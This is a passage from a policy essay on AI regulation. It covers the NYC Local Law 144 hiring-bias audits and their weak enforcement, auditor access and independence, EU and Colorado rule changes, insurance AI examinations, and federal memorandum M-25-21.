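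The medical device industry argues most forcefully that separate AI rules would overlap with device law. AdvaMed, the main US trade association, wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI-enabled devices, and many European manufacturers wanted to be regulated only under device law. Manufacturers already have to manage risks, test their products, and monitor them after sale. A second regime may require the same work in a different format, and two regulators may disagree about the same software. The health department relied partly on the same argument when it repealed its model card rule.

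President Trump added federal pressure in December 2025 with an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and named Colorado's act as an example of excessive regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a long lawsuit makes a legislature more willing to compromise.

### The case against it

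Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so nobody measured its costs or benefits. The main loss is the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, which may look reasonable. Researchers found the racial bias in the health score that predicted spending only when they compared nearly 50,000 patients. The new rights help people correct their own files but don't require anyone to make such a comparison.

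Older discrimination laws still apply, and supporters of the repeal can fairly say that biased systems were already illegal. But an April 2025 order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, the kind most likely to involve an algorithm. This leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and state officials.

Europe has delayed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, so a recruiter that screens 10,000 people a month will assess 160,000 before the duties start. The delay will be permanent for some hiring tools, because the exemption for systems already on the market now also covers tools that developers launch during those 16 months and then leave unchanged.

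Missing standards are a good reason to postpone some duties, but not all. A hospital doesn't need a European standard to give reviewers the authority to overrule a system, and a lender doesn't need one to keep its logs. The EU could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on technical tests.

The industry's case for a single regime is strongest for the developer's paperwork, because one assessor could check one file against both sets of requirements. Patients would lose nothing if the requirements stayed the same. The case is weaker for device users, because a regime written for manufacturers could leave hospitals with few duties or none. A legislator could give manufacturers the single procedure they want and keep a separate, short list of duties for hospitals.

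### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much depends on enforcement. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

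The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.60. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

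The city's rules sometimes let employers rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Pooling can hide a bad result, as this invented example shows.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers | 2,700 of 9,000 (30%) | 2,610 of 9,000 (29%) | 0.97 |
| This employer | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,790 of 10,000 (27.9%) | 0.93 |

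A candidate who reads the published summary sees 0.93 and has no reason to worry.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly: a tool's score must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other, or overrule the rest. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to tell anyone. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether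 an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

Some employers may also have had an audit and kept it private. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim, which might cost far more than the city's penalty of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year of use could in theory cost about $546,500. But an employer that thinks only of money would still skip a $30,000 audit if the chance of getting caught were below about 5.5%.

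The chance was very low. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of those about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

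Waiting for complaints makes little sense here, because a candidate who never received a notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. A better law would require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such a tool, with a penalty for a false answer. Failing to declare would then be a breach, and inspectors could check a random sample of the employers that answered "no". The EU AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring developers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database and public bodies to register their use of them, but private employers don't have to register theirs.

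### Access and independence for outside auditors

An auditor can calculate New York's ratios from a spreadsheet, but the ratios don't show whether a tool picks good candidates or why it rejects anyone. An auditor needs other kinds of access to check those things.

| What the auditor can examine | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Answers to test cases | Whether changing a name or sex changes the score |
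| Records of real decisions | Selection rates by group, and how often staff overrule the tool |
| Later outcomes | Whether errors fall mainly on one group |
| Training data and design documents | A badly chosen target, such as spending instead of illness |
| Code and settings | Rules that behave differently during a test |
| Interviews with staff and affected people | Practices that no file records |

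The last row would have mattered most in the Dutch childcare case, where much of the harm came from what officials did after the model selected a file. Developers will object to handing over code, but the auditor can examine it on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement doesn't cover the auditor's conclusions.

Auditors usually lose their independence because the client pays them and sets the scope of the audit. New York bars auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for reporting unfavorable results will find few clients. The client can also choose a question likely to produce a favorable result. For example, it might request an audit of one product for college graduates, then advertise the result as if it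 covered everything it sells. The client may also decide whether anyone else sees the report.

Similar weaknesses exist in Europe. Manufacturers choose and pay the notified bodies that assess their medical devices, although national authorities supervise those bodies. Most developers of Annex III systems, including hiring tools, may assess their own compliance. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign auditors at random, set the questions, and receive the report at the same time as the developer. It should also have a second auditor re-audit a few systems each year. If the second auditor finds a serious fault that the first one missed, the regulator has reason to doubt the first auditor's other reports.

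### Insurance examiners and federal agencies

Insurance regulators already have the access that most auditors lack, because state law lets them examine an insurer's files. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, has developed a set of questionnaires for these examinations, called an AI evaluation tool. The insurer reports how much AI it uses and for what, how it governs the systems, details of the high-risk ones, and the data they rely on. An examiner can start with a short form and ask for more only where the answers raise concerns.

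A group of states began testing the tool in 2026, in a pilot planned to run until September. The tool isn't a law, and each state decides whether to use it. It could cover decisions that general AI laws miss, such as a private insurer's refusal to pay for an operation. But the examiner needs to compare the insurer's answers with a sample of refused claims, because an insurer can describe an excellent review process that its staff have no time to follow. The answers are also normally confidential, so patients may never learn what the examiner found.

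The US government's rules for its own AI systems are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system.

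These duties are stricter than those Colorado now imposes on private companies, and they come from the same administration that opposed Colorado's earlier act. Their weakness is that each agency judges itself. Its own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency may argue that a score is only one factor among many. The officer must report waivers to the budget office, so a rising number of waivers would be a warning sign.

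Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, so a journalist or member of Congress can pick a listed system and ask for its test results. Nobody could usefully do this with the 373 New York employers that had posted nothing.
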